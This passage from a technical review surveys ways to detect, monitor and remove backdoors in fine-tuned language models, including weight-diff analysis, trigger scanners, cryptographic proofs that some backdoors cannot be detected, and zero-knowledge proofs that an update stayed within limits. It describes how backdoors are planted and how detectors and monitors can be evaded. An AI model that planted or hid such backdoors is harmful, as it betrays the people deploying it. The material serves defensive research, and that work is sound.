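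Bulut designed the summary around this kind of redirect, and the summary worked less well on other backdoors. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a new destination, but 6 of 15 that sent an additional request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged 2 of 16 models with two kinds of harmful change that another language model had proposed.

### Comparing outputs and activations

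A recipient can also run both models on the same text and compare the probabilities they give to each next token. Bulut did this with six ordinary coding tasks that didn't contain the trigger, along with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. Given this list instead of the weight summary, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters.

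This works because a backdoor can leave a slight trace on ordinary inputs. Without the trigger, the model may almost never show the hidden behaviour, but still give the words of that behaviour a higher probability than the base model does. For full fine-tunes, the difference between 46 and 40 could be due to chance. The two approaches missed different models, and together they caught all 47.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B. They chose words that name each hidden behaviour, such as "whale", and recorded the best rank each method gave any of these words among 72,558 candidates, where 1 is the top rank.

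| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Weights with a lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hateful sentence | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises one public figure | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Later layers rotate and mix a direction from the middle of a model before it reaches the output, so comparing it directly with the stored token vectors can give the wrong words. The lens, a matrix estimated from the base model, corrects for this by approximating what the later layers do.

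With the lens, the weight method put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The 12 settings were five backdoors, one trained in two ways, each in an ordinary version and a version designed to avoid detection. These results are for comparing methods and don't give a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list full of unrelated words.

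Poisoned examples also made up a large part of the training data in these studies: 4–22% in Bulut's experiments, 12.5% in Khilar's and 20–50% in those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Yet Tan and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned examples to implant a backdoor, even among 10,000. At such a low share, the main directions of Δ might reflect only the legitimate fine-tuning. Bulut's results suggest this too, since detection fell from 15 of 16 models at the highest share to 11 of 16 at the lowest.

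Khilar found, as did Petrowitsch and colleagues, that a fine-tuner who knows which method the recipient uses can defeat it while keeping the backdoor. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some specially built models, even full access to the weights does not help the recipient.

### Controls that expose false detections

A method can appear to find a backdoor when it has only found the training data. To check for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. For the four behaviours in the table, no method ranked the target words high in the control, so those results reflect the backdoor.

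The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Reading the weights brought up words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but in the LoRA version those words ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse and had no backdoor. The words were therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could turn it off. The weight-based signal in a tool for finding models with their refusals edited out has a similar weakness, according to Bulut, because it responds to any low-rank edit.

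Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers, using the directions that the updated matrices had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked first or second in four of six models. It also ranked high in the matching controls, because they had learned to respond to the phrase. An auditor would still have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

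Khilar dealt with this problem by also training the models on decoy phrases, most of which shared a word with the trigger but led to normal answers. So the method couldn't succeed just by finding a phrase that appeared often in training.

None of these controls covers a model honestly trained to talk about whales. Its weight difference would probably surface the same words as the whale backdoor, and the recipient would need a brief like the one in Bulut's study to know which of the two they had requested.

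### Monitoring a model in use

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the main directions of Δ to monitor a deployed model. For each direction, the monitor records the highest and lowest similarity with activations from normal traffic. It flags any input whose similarity falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

Widening the range makes false alarms rarer over time. After n − 1 normal inputs, the chance that the next normal input sets a new high or low in a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. The program uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 in a model with 32 layers, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 normal inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets records in several directions.

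Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all in models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, usually before the model had begun to answer. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger used words common in the normal traffic. The monitor flagged at most 0.7% of ordinary conversations.

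Tracking the directions caught more triggered prompts than measuring the amount of change. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, the monitor flagged 99–100% of triggered prompts, while a simpler method that measured only the distance between the two models' activations flagged between 12% and 97% at a 2% false-alarm rate. Detection was less reliable when Zhong and Raghunathan took their directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, without the base model. It was then perfect for some models and close to random for others.

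The same directions can reveal what an honest developer emphasised in training. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had a language model summarise the ones that matched each direction most strongly. Emojis came up in 2.3% of the summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, far more than for the other two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen included an emoji half the time, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

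However, the method can find only behaviour that occurs in the traffic it processes. If nobody has used the trigger yet, there is nothing to flag. The method is useful for stopping an attack on a deployed model, but a recipient can't use it to decide whether to accept the model.

### Recovering a trigger by running the model

Some methods need only the suspect model and try to extract its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on two observations. First, backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples and can reproduce them when given an almost empty prompt. Second, a trigger affects the model's internal calculations in recognisable ways. For instance, the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger, and the output becomes more predictable.

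The scanner generates 510 texts from the suspect model and looks for strings that recur. It scores pieces of these strings by how strongly they produce the internal signs of a trigger. It then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 "sleeper agents", models trained to repeat a fixed sentence when they see a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Detection varied by model family, from 12 of 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to four of six versions of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six.

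The scanner doesn't always need the complete trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly tested triggers that were fixed phrases, and a trigger that depends on meaning may leave no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from that model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

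Sampling can also miss triggers that are fixed phrases. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of their six backdoored models and ranked words by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th, even in a model with almost the same backdoor as the Microsoft sleeper agents. Neither study ran the complete scanner, so these results cast doubt on its first step but not necessarily on its overall detection rate.

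Other ways of finding triggers have done worse. According to Khilar, mathematical search methods in a public competition recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as random sentences did. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, assuming that the auditor already knew the hidden behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

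### Adapters and larger models

An adapter's weights can reveal a backdoor, although Bulut's weight summary did not detect one. According to Khilar's review of earlier research, classifiers trained on labelled examples have separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

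One of these studies used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Few recipients have such a collection. They could make one, but they would have to guess which kinds of backdoor to include. A classifier also returns only a label or a score, which the recipient can't compare with what they ordered.

These classifiers may not work as well on larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with seven billion, and a threshold that worked for one model did not work for another. Khilar also reports that TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, found that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a set of reference models for comparison, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

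A larger model isn't always harder to check. Bulut repeated a small part of the experiment on a model with one billion weights, almost four times as many as before. The reviewer flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones, and the revealing line in the summary stood out about twice as clearly. But the test used the same model family and the same redirect, and one billion weights is very small for a language model.

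Bulut describes a separate study of larger models, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could both inspect the weights and run the model. They examined 114 models with 8 to 31 billion weights, in which someone had planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of these and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. However, GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never cleared a model.

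### Why most alarms could be false

Even a low false-alarm rate causes problems when backdoors are rare. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains the kind of backdoor that Bulut studied, and a platform checks 100,000 updates from their weights:

```
backdoored:     100 × 85.1% flagged  ≈    85 alarms
clean:       99,900 × 2.19% flagged  ≈ 2,185 alarms
share of alarms that are correct     = 85 / 2,270 ≈ 4%
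```

About 96% of the flagged updates would be clean. The share depends heavily on how common backdoors are. A recipient with reason to think that one in ten updates from a particular fine-tuner is backdoored could take an alarm much more seriously:

| Reviewer in Bulut's study | Backdoored updates flagged | Clean updates flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is backdoored | Correct alarms if 1 in 10 is backdoored |
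|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple script reading the weight summary | 85.1% | 8.1% | 1% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra reading the weight summary | 85.1% | 2.2% | 4% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra reading the output comparison | 97.9% | 0.6% | 14% | 95% |

The last row relies on a single false alarm among 160 clean updates. The actual false-alarm rate could be almost 3%. If it is, and one update in 1,000 is backdoored, only about 3% of alarms would be correct.

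Zero false alarms in a small test can be misleading for the same reason. The Microsoft scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct at that rate.

A clean result is also some evidence against a backdoor, though not much. If GPT-6 Astra reads the weight summary and doesn't flag the update, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,600. This applies only to redirects like those in the study, because GPT-6 Astra missed most other kinds of harmful change.

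An alarm is more useful when it identifies a specific change, because the recipient can then check for it. For example, if the summary suggests that the fine-tuned model has learned to replace the endings of web addresses, the recipient can run both models on their own code and compare the probabilities each model gives to those endings.

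## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who holds all the weights?

Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical detector can find, even when the recipient can read every weight. The proofs cover much simpler models than today's language models, and most don't cover the case where the recipient also has a trusted base model for comparison.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

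Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable if it got past existing detectors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, replaced this with a precise definition based on a game. A referee tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or plant a backdoor in it. The recipient then examines the model and guesses whether it has a backdoor.

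```
advantage = 2 × (chance of a correct guess) − 1
```

A test's advantage ranges from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect test, so a test that is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

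The game has a black-box version, in which the recipient can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which they have all its weights. Both describe a trend as models grow, so neither gives an exact figure for a model of a particular size.

Detecting a backdoor means establishing that the model has one. Reconstructing it means finding which inputs activate it, and removing it means making the model behave properly on those inputs. A recipient may be able to do one of these but not the others.

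### A trigger that only its owner can make

The first result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The backdoored model contains the public key and checks each input for a valid signature, which triggers the backdoor. A recipient who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

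Even with all the weights, the recipient can't find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. But the signature check is part of the network, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that it is easy to discover by inspection. A recipient who finds the check has detected the backdoor, even though they can't activate it. They could then remove the check from the network or use the public key to block any input with a valid signature.

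Seeing old triggers does not help anyone make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. If the trigger is a fixed phrase instead, a single leaked prompt reveals it.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The second result gives a white-box guarantee, but only for a narrow class of models. These networks have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and leaves fixed while training the output layer. A dishonest trainer can use the agreed data and training procedure but draw the random weights from a slightly different distribution. Every input then has a nearby version that flips the model's answer.

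The proof shows that any efficient test that could tell the two kinds of random weights apart could also solve certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and they base newer encryption schemes on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks that use a different activation function, ReLU, which relies on the hardness of sparse PCA. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether long lists of random numbers vary slightly more along one hidden direction than along others, when that direction involves only a few positions in the lists.

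A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would not rule out this backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers were really random.

The lattice-based backdoor has two weaknesses. The same small change activates it on every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the change can use the backdoor. It also gives its owner little advantage over other people. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the model) that are stronger than the ones the backdoor provides.

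### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues go further and hide a backdoor from recipients with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random, stays frozen during training and compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs by very much.
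- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The honest and backdoored models then come from almost the same distribution, so no test can tell them apart with an advantage greater than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers into m = 100, this limit is 0.1, so even a test with unlimited computing power would be right only about 55% of the time. This part of the theorem needs no unproved assumption.

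The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model treats as almost identical. This could help get something past a filter, but it doesn't let the owner choose the model's output. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them. The proof that nobody else can do so efficiently assumes that lattice problems are hard.

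### Pretrained image classifiers

Neither of these white-box results applies to a model whose weights all come from ordinary training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case for pretrained image classifiers that end in one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Its method changes only weights in those layers and adds random noise to disguise the backdoor.

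Trained weights follow no known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues chose to represent an honest model with a copy of the clean model that has the same kind of noise as the backdoored model but no backdoor. They prove that no efficient test can reliably distinguish this noisy copy from the backdoored model if sparse PCA is hard and the hidden signal is weak enough relative to the noise. They also assume the noise leaves the clean model's answer unchanged on almost every input. In their tests, the noisy copy and the clean model agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of images.

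The experiments covered three architectures and three image datasets. The attack success rate ranged from 93.5% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and from 60.8% to 95.5% on the other two datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points.

Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noisy copies. This is about what chance would produce with ten models of each kind per setting. The measure counts doing worse than guessing the same as doing better, so a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16 on average. But in two of the nine settings, one detector reached 0.5. All three detectors search for a trigger, and none compares the model with its base.

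The table compares the four theorems:

| Result | Models covered | Who can't detect the backdoor | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Anyone who can only query the model, with limited computing power | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights | Anyone with all the weights but limited computing power | Lattice problems are hard, or sparse PCA for the ReLU version |
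| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, frozen, compressing first layer | Anyone with all the weights, even with unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Anyone with all the weights but limited computing power, when the alternative is a noisy clean model | Sparse PCA is hard, and the noise rarely changes an answer |

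None of the white-box theorems covers a fine-tuned language model. Kalavasis and colleagues proved a result that extends to language models, but it relies on a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this technique is far from practical, and the honest models must contain scrambled programs too. Eggen and colleagues report that Draguns and colleagues studied language models with backdoors that no efficient search can activate, even one that uses all the weights. Those backdoors are not fully hidden from someone who inspects the weights.

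Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two modern image architectures without adding noise. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but don't prove it, and they consider only recipients who have no clean model for comparison.

### What changes when the recipient has the base model

A recipient with a trusted W0 can examine the update as well as the delivered model. The theorems barely cover this case, so most of what follows is inferred from their conditions.

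The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues require the attacker to draw the random layer. If that layer is already part of the base weights W0, a fine-tuner would have to replace it to plant the backdoor, and subtracting W0 from the fine-tuned weights would reveal a change to weights that were supposed to stay fixed. These backdoors therefore threaten a recipient mainly when the provider of the base model is dishonest.

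Choudhary and colleagues' result applies more directly, because their attack starts from an existing model. Their proof also holds when the recipient knows the clean weights. But both models in their game contain added noise, so in either case the recipient would see from Δ that someone had added it. The proof shows only that the recipient can't tell whether the noise hides a backdoor.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy copy because it behaves like the clean model. Eggen and colleagues object that such a copy is no longer a naturally occurring model. This objection is strong for a recipient deciding whether to accept an update, because honest fine-tuners have no obvious reason to add random noise to the weights. The recipient would therefore lose little by rejecting both models.

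An update policy could enforce this, depending on what it limits. This too is an inference, since Choudhary and colleagues did not test update policies:

- A rank limit would probably reject the noise. In one of their networks, the attack adds independent noise to 39 columns of a matrix, which gives an update of rank 39.
- A sparsity limit would also reject it if the limit applied to each matrix separately. In ResNet-18, one of the other architectures, the attack changes all 5,120 weights of the final layer on CIFAR-10. That is only about 0.05% of the whole model, so a limit on the total could miss it.
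- A loose norm limit might accept both the noise and the backdoor. When the hidden signal is as weak as the theorem requires, it adds less than 2% to the norm of the noise in that layer.

A fine-tuner could leave out the noise to satisfy a rank or sparsity limit, but then the proof would no longer apply. A recipient who accepts quantised models can't reject an update just for being dense.

The models that Choudhary and colleagues tested may also be easier to detect than their theorem suggests. The theorem limits the ratio of the hidden signal's variance to the noise's variance in any one direction. For the final layer of ResNet-18, the formula gives about 17, but the lowest ratio in their experiments was about 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition concerns how the ratio grows in larger networks, not its value at one size. Even so, a recipient who subtracted W0 and split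 Δ into rank-one pieces should see a signal this strong. The standard estimates for random matrices, in units of the noise's standard deviation, are:

```
largest piece from the hidden signal ≈ √(10 × 9,200) ≈ 303
largest piece from the noise         ≈ √512 + √10    ≈ 26
```

The 10 is the number of changed columns, and the 512 is the number of weights in each. One piece about 12 times larger than the rest would stand out.

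On CIFAR-10, measuring accuracy would also distinguish most of the backdoored ResNet-18 models from the noisy copies, since the backdoored models averaged 78.3% and the noisy copies 86.8%. If the theorem's guarantee held for these models, no efficient test could distinguish them. The experiments show that the attack works and that three detectors miss it, but not that a recipient with the base model would miss it.

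### Poisoned examples can't hide a trigger in the same way

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a fine-tuner plants a backdoor only through poisoned training examples, a defender can reconstruct it with as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A labelled example here is an input marked as containing the trigger or not.

The proof is short. The attacker's training procedure takes m labelled examples and produces a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and get another model that recognises it:

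```
attacker:  m labelled examples → training → model that reacts to the trigger
defender:  m labelled examples → training → model that reacts to the trigger
```

If the attacker's procedure typically misses 2% of triggered inputs and reacts to 1% of others, the defender's copy should do about as well, and the defender can use it to screen inputs. Conversely, poisoned training can't teach the model a trigger condition that is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples.

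Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using two triggers that each depended on a secret key. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the key was simple, but neither did better than chance when the key made the trigger as hard to learn as a lattice problem.

This is consistent with the earlier theorems, because the attackers in those theorems tamper with the random numbers or write the backdoor into the weights. An untrusted fine-tuner can do either, so a recipient can rely on Kaneko's result only if they know the backdoor came from poisoned examples.

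The defender also needs the labelled examples, which the theorem assumes are available. Kaneko suggests collecting them through red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or by analysing attacks after they happen, but a recipient usually has none before accepting a model. If the trigger appeared in one of every ten million prompts, a recipient would need about 500 million prompts to collect 50 triggered ones, roughly the number of poisoned examples that Tan and colleagues needed. A recipient who had recognised that many would already know that the model had a backdoor.

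Kaneko explicitly treats reconstructing a backdoor from examples and getting those examples as separate problems. The theorem shows that reconstruction from examples is no harder than installation, but not that a defender can get the examples. An existing method for guessing triggers could supply the labels in some of the experiments, though the defender then needed more examples, especially for complex triggers. The result is most useful after an attack, when a defender has some triggered inputs and wants to block new variants.

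### Checking each input as it arrives

A recipient can also check each input for a trigger as it arrives, without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as another game. The attacker chooses an honest model that answers yes or no. The referee then draws a trigger at random from ordinary inputs, and the attacker must produce a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest model on at most a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which pair it has.

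One defence is to learn to predict the model's proper answer to a suspicious input from its answers to random inputs, almost all of which are unaffected by the backdoor. If repeated predictions mostly disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

With unlimited computing power, the success of this defence depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which models in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. The defender's best chance of winning is

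```
1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε
```

and never below 50%, since the defender can always guess. If the VC dimension is one million, the defence works well when the backdoor affects one input in a billion but may fail when it affects one in a million. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch here, because the collected answers are less likely to include a corrupted one. In ordinary validation, a rarer backdoor is harder to catch.

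Limited computing power makes defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient program can learn the class of models from examples. For some classes, such as small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defending is easier than learning. But they also prove, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. Neural networks can represent all such programs, so no efficient defence works for every neural network. The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary fine-tuning ever produces a network that can't be defended efficiently.

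The positive results depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues say that planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if attackers could choose the trigger, as a real fine-tuner can. A trusted W0 doesn't solve this problem, because the honest model in the game corresponds to an honestly fine-tuned version of W0, which the recipient doesn't have.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

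Some methods try to correct the model's answers whether or not it has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the trigger is a small change to the input, the noise masks it. The method assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and that the defender knows roughly how large the trigger can be. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger too large for the noise to mask.

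*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a later paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), describes ways to remove backdoors using known structure in the correct answers. According to Christiano and colleagues' summary of its 2024 preprint, one method corrects individual answers when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and another produces an entire clean model when a few simple wave patterns capture most of the correct function.

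A linear example shows how the recipient can avoid a backdoor without detecting it. If the correct function is f(x) = 3x, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any number r. To find f(7), the recipient could pick r = 5 at random and ask the model for f(12) and f(5). The answers, 36 and 15, give the correct result, 36 − 15 = 21. Even if 7 is the trigger, the recipient hasn't sent it to the model, and randomly chosen inputs are unlikely to hit the trigger. A language model's correct answers follow no known formula of this kind, so the recipient has no equivalent way to get an answer to a suspicious prompt without sending it.

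## Can a fine-tuner prove that the update stayed within agreed limits?

Customers of a hosted model usually can't subtract the base weights W0 from the fine-tuned weights W*, and neither can auditors when the fine-tuner treats W* as a trade secret. Shang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuner prove cryptographically that the hidden update stays within an agreed limit, a goal they call fine-tuning integrity. The mathematics behind their rank and sparsity proofs is sound, but their norm proof, as published, would usually accept an update 50% over the limit.

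### Commitments and policies

The base model's provider publishes a commitment to W0, and the fine-tuner publishes a commitment to W*. A commitment is a short value calculated from the data and some random numbers. It is binding, meaning nobody can later present different data that matches it, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is also binding, but anyone who guesses the data can confirm the guess by hashing it. The random numbers prevent this.

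Some kinds of commitment also allow arithmetic on hidden numbers. In a Pedersen commitment, g and h are public values, and r and s are random numbers known only to whoever made the commitments:

```
commitment to 7:            g^7 h^r
commitment to 5:            g^5 h^s
first divided by second:    g^2 h^(r−s)     a commitment to 7 − 5 = 2
```

If a weight is 5 before fine-tuning and 7 afterwards, anyone can calculate a commitment to the change without learning what the change is.

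The recipient's update policy sets separate limits for each block of the model, typically a single weight matrix, and the fine-tuner must provide a proof for every block. An example policy in the April 2026 version of the paper limits the rank of updates to the attention matrices, the norm of updates to the other layers, and the number of changed weights in the table of token vectors.

The system also covers a model that passes through several fine-tuners, each of whom proves that their own step complied. But ten updates of rank 8 can add up to an update of rank 80, so a recipient who cares about the total change needs a proof that compares the final model with the original W0.

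### What counts as a proof

Shang and colleagues require four properties:

- Completeness: if the update complies with the policy, an honest fine-tuner can produce a proof that the recipient will accept.
- Soundness: a fine-tuner with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted for an update that breaks the policy. Cryptographers often aim for a chance of about 2⁻¹²⁸.
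- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the update complies.
- Succinctness: the proof's size and the time needed to check it depend on the limits in the policy, and hardly at all on the number of weights.

To establish zero knowledge, cryptographers describe a simulator, a program that produces fake proofs without knowing the weights. If nobody can tell the fakes from real proofs, the real ones can't contain information about the weights. The simulator can choose the random test before preparing its answers, but a real fine-tuner has to commit to the weights first, so the simulator doesn't undermine soundness.

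### Rank: one equation at a random point

The rank proof turns each matrix into a polynomial with two variables. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. The rank-one update from the earlier examples, the column (0, 1, 2) times the row (0, 1, 2), becomes:

```
P(X, Y) = XY + 2XY² + 2X²Y + 4X²Y² = (X + 2X²)(Y + 2Y²)
```

Because the matrix has rank 1, its polynomial is a product f(X)g(Y). A matrix of rank r gives a sum of r such products.

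The fine-tuner commits to the factors as well as to the weights. The recipient then picks a random point, say X = 3 and Y = 5, and the fine-tuner reveals the value of each committed polynomial at that point, with a proof that the value is correct. The recipient checks one equation:

```
value for W* − value for W0  =  15 + 150 + 90 + 900  =  1155
f(3) × g(5)                  =  21 × 55              =  1155
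```

Suppose the update contains a 5 where it should contain a 4, which gives it rank 2. The first line becomes 1,380 and the check fails. The two sides differ by X²Y², which is zero only if X or Y is zero, so the check would also fail at almost any other random point. The fine-tuner could not fix this by committing to different factors, because no single product matches a rank-2 polynomial everywhere.

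By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a polynomial of total degree D that isn't zero everywhere is zero at a random point with probability at most D/q, where q is the number of values each variable can take. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, D is 4095 + 4095 = 8,190. With q around 2²⁵⁶, the chance that a false claim passes is below 2⁻²⁴³. For a limit of rank 8, the recipient has to check only 18 polynomial values, however large the matrix is.

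The equation has to hold exactly, so the rounding that follows an adapter merge would make an honest update fail the check. A fine-tuner could instead prove the rank of the update before rounding, but the proof would apply to a slightly different model from the one in use.

The published protocol also appears to fall slightly short of zero knowledge. It reveals the value of W*'s polynomial at the random point, so someone who guessed W* could calculate the same value and confirm the guess. Masking the revealed values with random numbers would be a standard way to prevent this.

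### Sparsity: a total with random multipliers

To prove that at most k weights changed, the fine-tuner commits to two lists, each with one entry per weight. The first has a 1 for every changed weight and a 0 for every other weight. The second contains the claimed change to each weight. The fine-tuner then proves that the first list adds up to at most k and that the second list is zero wherever the first is zero.

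The recipient still needs to know that no other weight changed. Checking every weight would take too long, so the recipient multiplies each change by a random number and compares totals. Suppose the policy allows three changes, but the fine-tuner made four and left one out of the list:

```
true changes          1    2    2    4
claimed changes       1    2    2    0
random multipliers    3    7    2    5

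true total       3×1 + 7×2 + 2×2 + 5×4 = 41
claimed total    3×1 + 7×2 + 2×2 + 5×0 = 21
```

The recipient never sees the true changes, so the fine-tuner proves their total from the two committed models by applying the multipliers to W* and W0 and subtracting the results. If the claimed list is wrong anywhere, its total still matches the true total with probability 1/q. Running t independent checks reduces this probability to 1/qᵗ, but one check is enough with a 256-bit q.

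A complete proof must also show that every mark is 0 or 1. Otherwise a fine-tuner could mark half the changes 1 and the other half −1, so that thousands of changes would be counted as zero.

### Norm: random signs

The norm proof multiplies each change by +1 or −1 at random and adds up the results to get a random projection of the update. For the four changes 1, 2, 2 and 4, the projection is 9 if all the signs are positive, but some other combinations give 1 or −1. The average of the squared projections over all combinations is 25, the square of the update's norm. Larger updates therefore tend to have larger projections.

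After the fine-tuner has committed to W*, the protocol generates m random sign patterns. The fine-tuner calculates the m projections, commits to them, and proves that each one is correct and within a threshold. The recipient accepts the update only if every projection passes. The order is essential here too, because a fine-tuner who knew the sign patterns in advance could choose a huge update whose projections were all zero. With 40 patterns and a matrix of 16.8 million weights, many such updates exist.

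### The trials

Shang and colleagues tested each proof on 500 updates that broke the corresponding limit. The rank and sparsity proofs rejected all 500, and the norm proof rejected 498. Rejecting all 500 shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.6%, by the 3/n rule. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a much stronger guarantee for the rank proof.

For a fine-tuned GPT-2 model divided into 73 blocks, the system took 6.2 minutes to generate the complete proof and 10.5 milliseconds to check it. The proof was 1.7 MB. But the prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments that the rank proof depends on, so these figures do not measure a complete cryptographic system.

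The April version reported that, for a far larger model with seven billion weights, a proof took 8.2 minutes to generate and 310 milliseconds to check, and was 3.8 MB in size. The files released with it contain artificial weights of the same dimensions instead of the original model. Neither set of results shows how the system would perform on a current language model with hundreds of billions of weights, and the April version describes proving at that scale as an unsolved engineering problem.

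### Recalculating the norm proof

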